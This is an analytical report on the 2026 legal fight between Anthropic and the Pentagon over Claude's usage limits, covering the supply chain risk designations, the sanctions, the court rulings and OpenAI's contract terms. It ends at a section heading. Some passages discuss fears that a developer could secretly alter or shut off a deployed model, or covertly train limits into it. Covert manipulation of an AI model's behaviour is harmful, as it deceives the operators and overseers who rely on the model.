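On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei and Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy. The account of the meeting comes from Heck, and the government did not dispute it. Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns about mass surveillance and autonomous warfare "understandable". He said the Department had many other suppliers, who had never raised such concerns and "would never hold any veto power" over it. He did not suggest that Claude was unsafe or insecure.

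He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on Friday 27 February to accept "all lawful uses", and made two threats. The first was to declare the company a supply chain risk and stop it from working with the Department, anyone affiliated with the Department, or any other agency. The second was to use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government direct private production for national defence. He said the Department might declare Anthropic essential to national security under that law and compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

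The two threats imply opposite judgements of the same company. The government designates a supplier as a risk when it wants to keep the supplier's products out of sensitive systems, and it uses the Defense Production Act when it wants to obtain products needed for national defence. The district court treated the threat to use the Act as evidence that Hegseth did not really fear sabotage.

Many customers who depend on a valuable product from an unreliable supplier have reason both to secure the supply and to look for a replacement, and a defender of Hegseth could say the Department was one of them. But that defense does not fit the danger the Department later described, that Anthropic might secretly alter a future model. Compulsion would give the company more motive to do that, and the Department would still need it to train each new version.

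The threats make more sense as bargaining. Amodei had offered to give up the military's business, which would have let Anthropic keep its principles. Under the first threat, Anthropic would lose other customers too if it left. Under the second, it would not be allowed to leave.

It is unclear what compulsion would have achieved. The carve-outs were only promises, so an order to supply Claude without them would not have changed how the model behaved. To remove refusals that came from Claude's training, the Department would have needed Anthropic to train a different model, which is a much bigger demand than supplying an existing one. The government chose to exclude Anthropic instead.

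### The refusal and the posts of 27 February

Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. He accepted that the Department, not private companies, makes military decisions, but wrote that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide the access the Department wanted.

President Trump replied on Truth Social, his social network, at 3:47 p.m. the next day, more than an hour before Hegseth's deadline. He directed every federal agency to "IMMEDIATELY CEASE" using Anthropic's technology, but gave agencies such as the Department six months to phase it out. He called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" that had tried to "STRONG-ARM" the Department. He wrote that if Anthropic did not help during the phase-out, he would use the "Full Power of the Presidency" to make it comply, with "major civil and criminal consequences".

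In a post on X a little over an hour later, Hegseth accused Anthropic of "arrogance and betrayal" and of trying to seize a veto over military operations. He directed the Department to designate the company a supply chain risk and added a much broader ban, under which "no contractor, supplier, or partner" of the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". He also required Anthropic to keep serving the Department for up to six months and called the decision final.

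Both men therefore expected continued service from a company they were expelling as a danger. Anthropic pointed out this contradiction in its emergency motion, according to a case summary of the D.C. Circuit litigation. The delay had a practical reason: the military had built Claude into its work and could not replace it overnight, and American operations against Iran began the next day. But if Hegseth believed that Anthropic might sabotage an operation, depending on the company during the first months of a war was especially risky.

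Anthropic answered the same day that "no amount of intimidation or punishment" would change its position on either use. It told customers that Hegseth had no legal power to stop contractors from doing unrelated business with the company, and that it would challenge any designation in court.

### The letters and the "very close" email

The Department produced its formal justification after Hegseth had announced the designation. Michael wrote his risk memorandum on Monday 2 March, the first working day after the announcement, and Hegseth signed the designation on Tuesday. The only earlier document in the file was a background report on Anthropic that an outside firm had prepared by 26 February. The district court found no evidence in that report of the risks Michael described.

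Michael argued that a "potentially manageable" business negotiation had become an unacceptable threat. He said the risk rose first when Anthropic insisted on limits beyond the law, then when it allegedly asked for an approval role, then when it became "increasingly hostile" in the press, and finally when one of its leaders questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. All four steps concern what Anthropic said or asked for, and none is a technical discovery.

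On 4 March Anthropic received a letter under section 3252 and a notice under section 4713. The letter took effect immediately and gave the company 30 days to appeal to the Department. In its brief to the appeals court, Anthropic says it did not receive the full section 4713 determination until 19 March, ten days after it sued.

That same morning, Michael emailed Amodei about the contract. He thanked Amodei for sending a draft quickly and wrote, "I think we are very close here." He apparently attached his own new wording and said he hoped it would work because he was "running out of time". Two days earlier, he had described Anthropic as a "hostile party".

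The court's order does not quote either draft, so it does not show what wording the two men still disagreed on that morning. Their disagreement in principle had not changed since autumn, but a draft could have obscured it, for example by forbidding mass surveillance only as far as existing law forbids it. That wording would have given the Department its "all lawful uses" term in substance and left Anthropic with limits in name only. A clause against analyzing purchased data about Americans would have placed a real limit on the Department, because the law permits most of that work.

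Michael must have been either ready to accept a real limit, and so depart from Hegseth's January rule, or expecting Anthropic to give way after months of refusing. He was still trying to buy from the company when it received its designation. The government's lawyers later cited the continuing talks as proof that officials were not punishing Anthropic for its public statements. The district court concluded that some officials were making a public example of the company while others still hoped for a quiet deal.

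The talks produced no deal. Also on 4 March, The Information published an internal memorandum in which Amodei called much of what OpenAI and the Department were telling the public "straight up lies" and told staff that the administration disliked Anthropic for supporting AI regulation and not supporting Trump. The publication cannot have helped the talks, but the court did not say in its account whether it ended them. The next day, Amodei (2026) wrote in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that the company saw "no choice" but to sue.

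### Whom each measure reached

The measures differed greatly in scope, and Hegseth's post of 27 February mixed two of them together. The table lists each measure separately. The district court temporarily blocked several of the measures on 26 March and issued its final ruling in August.

| Measure | Whom it reached | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Ending the Department's own contracts | Anthropic | Accounts differ |
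| Trump's order to stop using Claude | Every federal agency | Blocked from 26 March |
| Hegseth's ban on dealings | Every company that does business with the military, including for unrelated work | Blocked from 26 March |
| Designation under section 3252 | Contractors and subcontractors on the Department's national security systems | Blocked from 26 March |
| Exclusion under section 4713 | Contractors and subcontractors on the Department's information systems | In force since March |
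| Defense Production Act | Anthropic | Threatened only |

Neither designation affects a company that makes tyres for army trucks and uses Claude to answer its customers' questions, because it does not put Claude into any military system. Under Hegseth's ban, that company would have had to stop either using Claude or supplying the army. A company that builds Claude into an intelligence database would have come under both designations and the ban.

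The ban mattered most for Anthropic's large shareholders Amazon and Google, which also do business with the Department. Taken literally, it would have forced both to choose between Anthropic and the military. The government's lawyers later conceded that no statute authorized the ban and asked the court not to read it literally. But Hegseth did not withdraw it, and several law firms sent alerts suggesting that defence contractors reconsider their ties with Anthropic.

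On 5 March the Department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products from "all DoW systems and networks" within 180 days. The order seems to go further than section 3252, which covers only national security systems, such as those used for intelligence, command and weapons. The officer also told staff to write the prohibition into all current and future contracts with defence suppliers.

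Civilian agencies had already begun to act on Trump's order. On 27 February, the General Services Administration suspended Claude on USAi, its platform for offering AI models to other agencies, and the government's personnel office blocked access. State Department staff were told to "cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP". The Federal Housing Finance Agency, which oversees the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, ended all use. The Treasury, the nuclear regulator and the Department of Homeland Security followed within days.

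Few of these agencies had any use for autonomous weapons, and a housing regulator has little need for mass surveillance. The government's public reasons do not explain why they had to stop using Claude. In April, acting Attorney General Todd Blanche wrote that the military needs "full access" to Anthropic's models if it builds them into sensitive systems, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. That is a reason to keep Claude out of military systems unless Anthropic accepts the Department's terms, but not to remove it from an office that regulates mortgages.

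The Department could have ended only its own agreements with Anthropic. Its lawyers gave one good reason why this might not have been enough: doing so would not have removed Claude from the software of prime contractors such as Palantir. The district court replied that Michael had not raised this concern in his memorandum, and that ordinary procurement rules can also exclude subcontractors. Section 4713, as the D.C. Circuit describes it, does let an agency bar subcontracts that use a particular supplier.

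### What the sanctions cost

The direct contract, awarded in July 2025 and worth at most $100 million a year on average, was the smallest part of what Anthropic stood to lose. It is unclear whether the Department ended every agreement. According to the case summary from the D.C. Circuit litigation, the Department cancelled its contracts with Anthropic, but government lawyers told the California court that Anthropic's federal contracts had not yet ended.

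Anthropic told the court that if all the sanctions stood, its revenue from defence contractors and other clients connected with the Department would fall by 50% to 100%, and its total revenue for 2026 would fall by "multiple billions of dollars". Even a loss of $2 billion would be 20 times the award's yearly average. The comparison is rough because Anthropic also earned military income through partners, but it suggests that most of the threatened damage would come from losing other customers' business.

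The losses that Anthropic could document by late March were smaller:

- **A lost contract.** One partner, which had a multi-million-dollar annual contract with Anthropic, replaced Claude with a rival model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration.
- **Worried customers.** More than 100 business customers asked about the sanctions and expressed fear or doubt about dealing with the company. Investors raised similar concerns.
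- **Defence contractors.** Many of those using Claude in government work began looking for ways to stop.

Amodei had sounded much calmer in public. In a statement on 5 March, he wrote that the "vast majority" of customers were unaffected, because the designation applied only to the use of Claude as a direct part of contracts with the Department. This is compatible with the forecast, because he was describing the legal reach of a letter, while the forecast covered all the sanctions together, including a ban broad enough to frighten customers the letter did not cover. He also had an obvious reason to reassure customers, and the company had a reason to stress its losses in court.

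His reassurance counted against Anthropic in April, when the appeals court refused to suspend the section 4713 exclusion. In its *Order* (2026), the D.C. Circuit found the amount of financial harm "not fully clear" and saw some evidence that Anthropic had profited from its refusal. The judges quoted Amodei telling employees that the public saw them as "the heroes" and that the company was second in the App Store (reprinted in The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026). App downloads can bring in revenue, but a ranking does not show how much, or whether it made up for lost government work.

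Government lawyers made a similar argument in California, pointing to Anthropic's growing revenue and rising valuation. The district court gave this little weight because its injunction had suspended most of the sanctions on 26 March, when Trump's order and Hegseth's ban had been in effect for only 27 days. Anthropic's growth after that is weak evidence of what a full year of both measures would have done, and the forecast of billions remains untested for the same reason.

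The sanctions also affected other companies. Several trade associations told the California court of "contracts terminated, partnerships frozen, workflows thrown into disarray". Their members did not know what to do about products that already contained work done with Claude. For example, it was unclear whether a contractor had to remove code from a logistics program if its engineers had used Claude to write that code a year earlier. The associations also feared that the government could treat their members the same way without any findings or procedure. In a separate brief, 38 employees of major AI companies warned that the sanctions would discourage professional debate about the technology's dangers.

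The uncertainty has outlasted the injunction. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) argues that the September ruling for the Department lets more kinds of conduct count as a supply chain risk. CCIA is a trade association for computer and communications companies and supported Anthropic in the case.

In autumn 2026, as it prepared to sell shares to the public, Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that the government's actions and attitudes towards the company could still cause lost revenue, disruption and damage to its reputation. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reported the warning, which covers more than the dispute over the carve-outs. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Warns Government Attitudes May Hurt Customer Ties, IPO Prospectus Shows* (2026) points out that companies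 routinely warn about changes in policy, especially if they sell to the government.

Anthropic's S-1 filing lists the Pentagon among its risk factors, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026). Anthropic also told investors that its stance on AI safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (quoted in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*, Stanciuc, 2026). Companies have a legal interest in listing every danger they can think of, so the warning doesn't measure actual loss. But it shows that Anthropic still regarded its public positions as a business risk seven months after the injunction.

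### The government's interest in Mythos

On 7 April, less than five weeks after the designation letters arrived, Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which uses its Mythos model for defensive cybersecurity, including finding weaknesses in software before attackers do. The government wanted this capability, and Anthropic had briefed senior officials at several agencies before it let anyone outside the company use the model. It later gave government partners access and spent its own resources helping to secure critical software, at no cost to national security customers.

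On 17 April Amodei and senior White House officials discussed working together on Mythos. Anthropic's evidence describes the talks as "productive and constructive". News reports around that time said that the White House budget office was preparing rules for agencies to use the model, and that the National Security Agency (NSA) and NASA had begun to deploy it.

If the reports are right, the NSA, which is part of the Department, was adopting a new Anthropic model while the rest of the Department was under orders to remove the older ones. The district court noted that the government offered no evidence to explain why it would work this way with a company it considered an intolerable risk.

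Officials may have considered Mythos less risky because they could test a cybersecurity model in isolation, without building it into a command system. They also had a strong reason to consider a tool that might find flaws in the government's own software. But a model that does this work identifies the software's weakest points, so using it would make little sense if officials suspected sabotage. Another possibility is that the offices disagreed. White House officials had reasons to want Mythos, while Hegseth had publicly called his decision final.

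The court's order does not state whether agencies accepted Anthropic's two carve-outs in order to use Mythos. They would have lost little by accepting, because defensive cybersecurity requires neither mass surveillance of Americans nor weapons that choose their own targets. The agencies' interest in Mythos therefore does not show that the government now accepted a supplier's limits on military work.

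It did not bring the Department back either. In June, Hegseth posted that the Department had thrown Anthropic out "forever", and the Department announced it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows to other models, according to Fortune (2026). In September, the Department said it had stopped using Anthropic's products. By then, the exclusion under section 4713 was the only designation still in force.

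## What the courts decided

The exclusion under section 4713 outlasted the other sanctions because a different court reviewed it, under a broader definition of risk. In August 2026, Judge Rita Lin of the federal district court in northern California ruled against most of the government's actions against Anthropic. A month later, two of the three judges on a D.C. Circuit panel held that section 4713 allowed the Department to exclude Claude.

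### Why there were two cases

Hegseth invoked two laws in the same week, and challenges to actions under them go to different courts. Section 4713 is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA), which gives a company 60 days after receiving notice of an exclusion to petition the D.C. Circuit, as Hickey (2026) explains in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination*. Challenges under section 3252 are not reserved for that court, so Anthropic challenged the section 3252 designation in a district court under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets judges set aside unlawful agency decisions. The same suit also challenged Trump's order and Hegseth's ban on dealings.

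Congress wrote section 3252 after becoming concerned in 2010 that a global technology industry had left the Department open to attack through the equipment it buys. The two definitions of a supply chain risk differ in a few important words.

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" it | A list that includes sabotage, maliciously adding an unwanted function, and "manipulate" |
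| What they might do it to | National security systems, such as those for intelligence, command and weapons | Products in an agency's information systems |
| Possible result | Someone spies through the system, or denies, disrupts or degrades its use | Includes denying the product's function |
| Who reviews a decision | A district court | Only the D.C. Circuit |

An American company openly arguing with its customer is certainly a "person", but not obviously an "adversary". Someone can "manipulate" a machine's controls without ill will, whereas "subvert" suggests hostility. Both lists also include plainly hostile acts, so the judges had to decide whether those acts narrow the meaning of the words listed with them. They had little precedent for section 4713, which the Yale law blog Notice & Comment calls "rarely used".

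### The injunction of March 2026

On 26 March Judge Lin issued a preliminary injunction, which holds until the court decides the case. It stopped the government from carrying out Trump's order, Hegseth's ban and the section 3252 designation, and restored the situation as it stood on 27 February, before the two men posted. The Department could still do anything it could lawfully have done that day, including replacing Claude with another company's model.

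The government appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for California, on 2 April. It did not ask that court for an emergency suspension of the injunction, which seems odd if officials thought Anthropic might sabotage military systems. But the exclusion under section 4713 still kept Claude out of new work for the Department, so the government had less need to hurry. Both sides later agreed to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit had ruled.

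### The August ruling on speech

Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California decided the California case on 27 August without a trial, because the parties agreed on the facts that mattered. In her order, she described the government's evidence as "slim". Michael's four-page memorandum contained the whole rationale.

Her main finding was that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, which the First Amendment forbids. To prove retaliation in her court, a company must show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government then loses unless it shows that it would have done the same thing anyway.

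The government argued that the case involved only bargaining over a contract, not speech. Lin responded by citing *Janus* (2018), in which the Supreme Court held that negotiations with a public body can raise matters of great public concern. Anthropic had been discussing how the government should use powerful AI, and she thought that issue went well beyond the terms of one contract.

Lin relied largely on the officials' own words as evidence of motive. Hegseth had attacked Anthropic's "arrogance" and "rhetoric", and Michael had cited the company's conduct in the press as one reason for calling it a risk. Hegseth had also announced the punishment on social media before anyone had made the formal findings. She thought this made little sense unless he wanted to make a public example of Anthropic.

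The government's best reply was that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused the contract term quietly. Lin rejected this for two reasons. The Department had worked under Anthropic's restrictions for two years without calling the company a risk. Its lawyers had also written that Anthropic might secretly alter a future model regardless of the Department's rights under the contract. She took this as a concession that signing on 27 February would not have spared Anthropic the sanctions.

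The second reason is weaker than the first. A customer has less reason to suspect that a supplier will secretly train its objections into the next model if the supplier accepts every lawful use. The Department could therefore have feared secret changes and still have dropped the matter if Anthropic had signed.

Courts give the government more freedom to react to the speech of its employees and contractors than to the general public's. Lin held that this rule did not apply, because a customer has no power to forbid other companies to trade with a supplier. She found that the government would lose even under that rule. At the hearing, the government's lawyer was "reticent to offer" a yes or no when she asked whether officials could end a contract purely to stop public criticism of the president.

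### The August ruling on procedure and the statute

Lin also found that the government had denied Anthropic the due process, or fair procedure, that the Fifth Amendment guarantees. The measures damaged the company's reputation and took away its right to compete for federal work. Without a real emergency, officials should have given it notice and a chance to reply before acting.

Lin relied on a decision that the D.C. Circuit had issued nine days earlier. The Department had put Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors, on a public list of "Chinese military companies". The appeals court held that the Department should first have shown Hesai the unclassified evidence and let it answer. Lin saw no reason to give an American company less protection. She also thought a hearing could have changed the result, because Michael's main fear was that Anthropic might interfere with Claude during an operation,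 and the company could easily have explained that it had no access to installed models.

The section 3252 designation failed for further reasons. Lin read the statute's definition as covering "covert acts or hacks", not positions a supplier takes openly in negotiation. The Department's 2012 instructions had described the danger as sabotage or subversion by foreign intelligence services, terrorists or "other hostile elements". Michael had written that Anthropic's terms gave the company an "operational veto" and that this alone met the definition. Lin wrote that, on that view, any vendor that asked awkward questions or bargained stubbornly could become an adversary of the United States, and the statute would no longer restrain the Secretary.

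Hegseth had also skipped required steps. Before using section 3252, the Secretary must decide in writing that no less intrusive measure would work and tell congressional committees which alternatives he considered. Hegseth declared that none would work, but neither the files nor his six identical letters to the committees discussed any alternatives. The Department's regulations also call for a risk assessment by the Under Secretary for Intelligence. Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic at the time, wrote it instead. He explained that a reorganization had given his office the job, but did not claim that anyone had amended the regulations.

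The government's reasons also changed during the case. On 17 March Michael swore that Anthropic's leaders were "reasonably likely" to alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. In his next statement, a week later, he discussed only the risk in future versions. Lin concluded that the official reasons were a pretext, based on this change, the haste and Michael's continued bargaining with Amodei.

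Lin ruled against Anthropic on some points. She rejected its claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, because the company had not shown which limit on those powers he had broken. She also ruled in favor of agencies that had taken no part in the sanctions, such as the Federal Reserve Board and the Social Security Administration.

More importantly for the limits themselves, the judge did not order anyone to buy Claude. The Department remains "free to select the AI vendor of its choice", and agencies may still end their contracts with Anthropic by lawful means. Her ruling protects a supplier from punishment for publicly defending its limits, but does not give it a right to keep a customer that objects to them.

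### The D.C. Circuit before its ruling

Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to suspend the section 4713 exclusion until the court could decide the case. On 8 April, Judges Karen LeCraft Henderson, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao refused, but agreed to hear the case quickly. They weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the Department obtains AI in wartime. Henderson later sided with Anthropic, which is consistent with joining this order because a court can refuse interim relief without deciding who is right.

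The two courts' interim orders differed, so Anthropic could not work on Pentagon contracts but could still serve other agencies. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reported at the time that defence contractors could use Claude for anything except their Pentagon work.

Many outsiders then filed briefs supporting Anthropic, among them 149 former judges, former heads of the armed services, Catholic theologians, and employees of OpenAI and Google. In TechNet's *Trade Associations Amicus Brief* (2026), industry groups complained that the Department had in effect barred a company from government contracts without following the procedure required for debarment.

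Only one brief supported the government. In it, the America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank close to President Trump, argued that a vendor able to withhold or alter critical technology, or attach conditions to it, can endanger operations even if it does not intend sabotage. The majority reached a similar view.

### The majority's reading of "manipulate"

On 25 September the court ruled 2–1 for the Department. Katsas wrote the opinion and Rao joined it. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), an article on a site that follows AI lawsuits, quotes the main passages.

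The majority read section 4713 to apply when anyone, even without a bad motive, could manipulate how a product is built or works and so deny users one of its functions. Katsas accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions", but wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic decides through training which tasks Claude will refuse, and so denies users those functions.

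Anthropic argued that it could not access a model once the Department had installed it. The majority found this irrelevant, since the Department will need new versions and cannot rely on systems "trapped in amber". Each new version gives Anthropic another chance to decide how Claude behaves. This is a better argument than Michael's original fear of a shutdown during a battle, because it doesn't depend on Anthropic having secret access.

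The majority also said the Department did not have to try something milder, because prime contractors had built Claude into their own products and officials would have had to examine every use by every contractor. Katsas wrote that Hegseth could choose "a clean break" over the delay, cost and uncertainty of that review. The majority was more willing than Lin to accept this kind of practical reason.

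The majority held that any mistake in giving Anthropic notice had done no harm. The Department sent Anthropic its supporting materials on 19 March, Anthropic responded, and Hegseth refused on 3 June to change his decision. Katsas reasoned that an earlier chance to reply would not have helped the company, since it had "already mounted a failed challenge". He also held that the need to act quickly allowed the Department to hear Anthropic after excluding it instead of before.

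This part of the opinion is hard to reconcile with the court's decision on Hesai a month earlier. In that case, as Lin quoted it, the court said it "cannot presume" that an earlier chance to respond would have made no difference. Hegseth had also publicly called his decision final in February, which may well have made him harder to persuade in June than before he announced anything.

### Whether speech or the contract caused the exclusion

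Katsas agreed with Lin that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety, and that the exclusion was serious enough to count as retaliation if that speech had caused it, but he found that it had not. His reasoning, reprinted in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), rests mainly on the order of events. Anthropic had called for limits on AI since its founding, yet the Department had given it an award and sought more work with it. The talks continued even after Amodei's January essay. The Department acted only after the company refused the "all lawful uses" term.

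He gave little weight to Hegseth's insults, writing that such language "seldom provides a sound basis" for judging whether an official has acted lawfully. He wrote that the post containing them was mostly about the refusal, and that the "nub of this dispute was contractual."

The two judges used the same kind of argument to reach opposite results. Katsas noted that the Department had tolerated Anthropic's advocacy for two years, while Lin noted that it had tolerated the company's restrictions for just as long and raised the threat only after newspapers had reported the dispute. The timing cannot show which of the two prompted the Department's action, because Amodei both refused the term and publicly criticized the Department in his statement of 26 February.

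Katsas and Lin also applied different tests. Katsas required Anthropic to prove that its speech caused the exclusion. Lin required it to prove only that its speech was a substantial motive, and then made the government show that it would have acted anyway. Lin's test is much easier for a company to pass when officials have mixed motives.

Other evidence favours Katsas on the exclusion itself. Hegseth first threatened a designation on 24 February, two days before Amodei's statement, and tied the threat to the contract term. The wider measures fit Lin's account better, because they reached agencies and companies not involved in the dispute over military terms. The majority's reasoning is weakest on Michael's memorandum. Michael counted Anthropic's public statements as part of the risk, and the Department also relied on his memorandum for the exclusion.

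### Judge Henderson's dissent

Henderson had shown her view at the hearing in May, where she called the Department's actions "spectacular overreach", as Whitford (2026) reported in *US panel weighs if Anthropic risk finding within bounds or ‘spectacular overreach’*. In her dissent she concluded that Anthropic did not meet section 4713's definition of a supply chain risk. (The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary of the D.C. Circuit case has her saying the opposite, apparently because someone left out a "not".)

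The judge interpreted "manipulate" in light of the other verbs in the definition. "Sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function" both describe hostile acts, so she limited "manipulate" to acts that are deliberately subversive and deceptive. Judges often interpret a word in a list by the words around it. For example, if a sign forbids "knives, guns and other items" on a plane, "other items" presumably means other dangerous items.

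In her reading, the law does not cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes. She warned that any company replacing Anthropic would also have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk being labeled a national security threat. Because she thought the statute did not authorize the exclusion, she did not need to decide whether it was retaliation.

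Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, similarly criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary in key parts of its ruling when Congress's own words point to a narrower set of threats. The majority can reply that Congress had section 3252 as a model and still wrote "any person" instead of "an adversary". That is a good argument about who can pose a risk, but a much weaker one about what they must do to pose it, because an ordinary supplier can commit sabotage too.

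### How both rulings can stand

The D.C. Circuit wrote that it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the narrower definition in section 3252, but held that they did not control its own review because Congress had given it sole authority over section 4713. A company can therefore be a supply chain risk under one law but not the other, and neither court has to defer to the other.

The two rulings are harder to reconcile on the Constitution. Lin found that officials had retaliated and that there was no emergency. The majority found no retaliation and enough urgency to act first. The courts were reviewing different measures, so neither order requires an agency to do something the other forbids. But both courts were judging the same officials' motives in the same week, and it is hard to believe that both described those motives correctly.

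The table shows what each ruling left in place.

| Measure | Legal position |
|---|---|
| Exclusion under section 4713 | In force; Anthropic cannot supply Claude for the Department's information systems, directly or through a contractor |
| Designation under section 3252 | Set aside by Lin |
| Trump's order to all agencies | Agencies that took part may not carry it out |
| Hegseth's ban on dealings with Anthropic | Set aside by Lin |

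Civilian agencies may therefore use Claude but are not required to. Defence contractors may use it for their commercial customers, but not in anything they supply for the Department's systems.

### The rehearing petition and the appeals

On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, before either the same three judges or the full court. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's main complaint, that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without evidence of hostility or bad motive. The company also argues that Hegseth skipped the notice Congress required, and that the ruling conflicts with Supreme Court decisions, the D.C. Circuit's own precedents and Lin's judgment.

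The petition was still undecided on 20 November, when Morse predicted that the full court would take the case. The exclusion remains in force, and a decision to rehear the case would not by itself lift it.

If Anthropic wins, the court's reasoning would also matter. If the full court adopts Henderson's reading, the Department cannot use section 4713 against a supplier for its openly stated terms. If the court finds only that Anthropic should have had earlier notice, it might send the decision back to the Department without cancelling it, as it did in Hesai's case. Hegseth could then give proper notice, listen to Anthropic and exclude the company again.

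The California case may also continue. The government's appeal to the Ninth Circuit concerned the temporary injunction, which Lin's final judgment has replaced, so a challenge to her August ruling would normally need a new appeal. It is unclear whether the government has filed one. When Lin ruled, the government asked her to delay the permanent injunction for seven days, and she refused because it had obeyed the temporary one for five months without identifying any harm.

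### What the September ruling means for carve-outs

Under the majority's reading, a limit that a supplier states openly can itself count as the risk, and the supplier cannot use its honesty, its good intentions or the Department's earlier acceptance of the same limit as a defense.

The ruling leaves some doubt about limits that exist only in a contract. Anthropic's two carve-outs were contract terms and did not change how Claude behaved, so it is a stretch to say that they manipulated the model. The majority may have treated Anthropic's refusal as evidence that it might train the same principles into the next version. But Katsas also wrote that Anthropic manipulates Claude's "function, use and operation", and a contract term certainly restricts use. On either reading, a supplier that insists on a carve-out risks exclusion.

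Almost any AI developer would meet the first part of the test, because every developer of a large model trains it to refuse some requests and could change those refusals in the next version. In California, the government conceded that Claude is no riskier as a technology than any other model whose workings are opaque. Anthropic differed from other developers in refusing the term, which is why Henderson thought its replacement would face the same pressure.

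Ordinary software could also meet the definition. Suppose a company licenses a mapping program to the Department for 1,000 users and openly blocks the 1,001st. It has designed the program to deny its function to someone, though without any malice. No sensible official would call this a threat to national security, and the Department would still have to justify excluding the company on that basis. But the definition would do little to protect the company, which would have to rely on the official's good sense and a court's deferential review.

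In the majority's defence, a law about risk can reasonably look at the result of a supplier's actions rather than the motive. When software does not carry out an officer's order, the Department is just as badly off whether the supplier acted from conscience or spite. But the Department could already avoid a supplier whose terms it disliked by buying from another one and writing that choice into its contracts. Section 4713 adds an official finding that the supplier endangers national security.

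A developer that wants limits might now be tempted to train them secretly into its model instead of writing them into a contract. The Department would find them much harder to detect, but the developer would face greater legal risk if anyone found out, because secretly altering a product is close to what both statutes plainly forbid.

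## What other developers accepted, and the rules written since

Judge Henderson warned in September that any company replacing Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands. The likely replacements, OpenAI, Google and xAI, held awards of the same size as Anthropic's and had already agreed by 27 February to let the Department use their models in any "lawful" scenario, according to Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026).

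OpenAI and Google both say they share Anthropic's two limits. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said so a few hours before Trump ordered agencies to drop Claude. If both companies' contracts contain those limits, the Department punished Anthropic for terms it gave the other two. The public wording suggests that neither company got a firm ban on autonomous weapons. But OpenAI got a clause on purchased data that is in some ways stricter than Anthropic's.

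### OpenAI's first wording

On 28 February OpenAI published extracts from its contract together with three "red lines": no mass domestic surveillance, no directing of autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions, such as a "social credit" system that scores citizens. The contract begins by letting the Department use the models "for all lawful purposes". Nearly every restriction after that refers to a law or one of the Department's own policies. OpenAI added a further clause on surveillance on 2 March.

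| OpenAI's clause | What it adds to existing rules |
|---|---|
| The models may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Department policy requires human control | Nothing |
| The Department must test autonomous and semi-autonomous systems under Directive 3000.09 | Nothing now; perhaps a fixed standard if the Department loosens the directive |
| The models may not take other high-stakes decisions that the same rules reserve for a human | Nothing |
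| Intelligence staff must follow the Fourth Amendment, FISA, Executive Order 12333 and Department directives | Nothing |
| No "unconstrained monitoring" of US persons' private information | Very little |
| No domestic law enforcement except as the law permits | Nothing |
| No deliberate surveillance of US persons, including with purchased data (added 2 March) | A real limit, with gaps |

If a clause repeats the law, officials who break the law with OpenAI's model also break the contract, and OpenAI can end it without waiting for somebody to win a lawsuit. But such a clause cannot prevent anything the government's lawyers consider legal.

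OpenAI's red line and its contract differ most clearly on weapons. The red line rules out using its models to direct autonomous weapons, while the contract rules this out only where existing rules require human control. No federal statute bans these weapons, and Directive 3000.09 lets senior officials approve them. Once they have approved a weapon that picks its own targets, the clause gives OpenAI no obvious ground to object. OpenAI said it was confident that its models could not power such weapons, but that confidence has to rest mainly on its technical safeguards.

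The original surveillance wording was not much stronger. A programme with written procedures and an internal approval step is arguably not "unconstrained", and the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) had both when it kept Americans' phone locations in a separate database. The Department's manual also treats data that anyone can buy as publicly available, so officials could deny that it was "private information". To profile 91,000 phone owners in one city, an agency would have needed a foreign intelligence purpose, and a search for foreign agents might have been enough.

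OpenAI replied to this criticism that the Department considered mass domestic surveillance illegal and had no plans for it, and that the contract made this explicit. That answers the criticism only if the Department counts the analysis of purchased data as mass surveillance. Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use*, a long critical essay on the phrase, reports that many observers suspected OpenAI's safeguards had to be weaker, or even toothless, because Hegseth had refused to concede these points to Anthropic. His refusal is indirect evidence, but the text of the contract's first version supports the suspicion.

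### The amendment on purchased data

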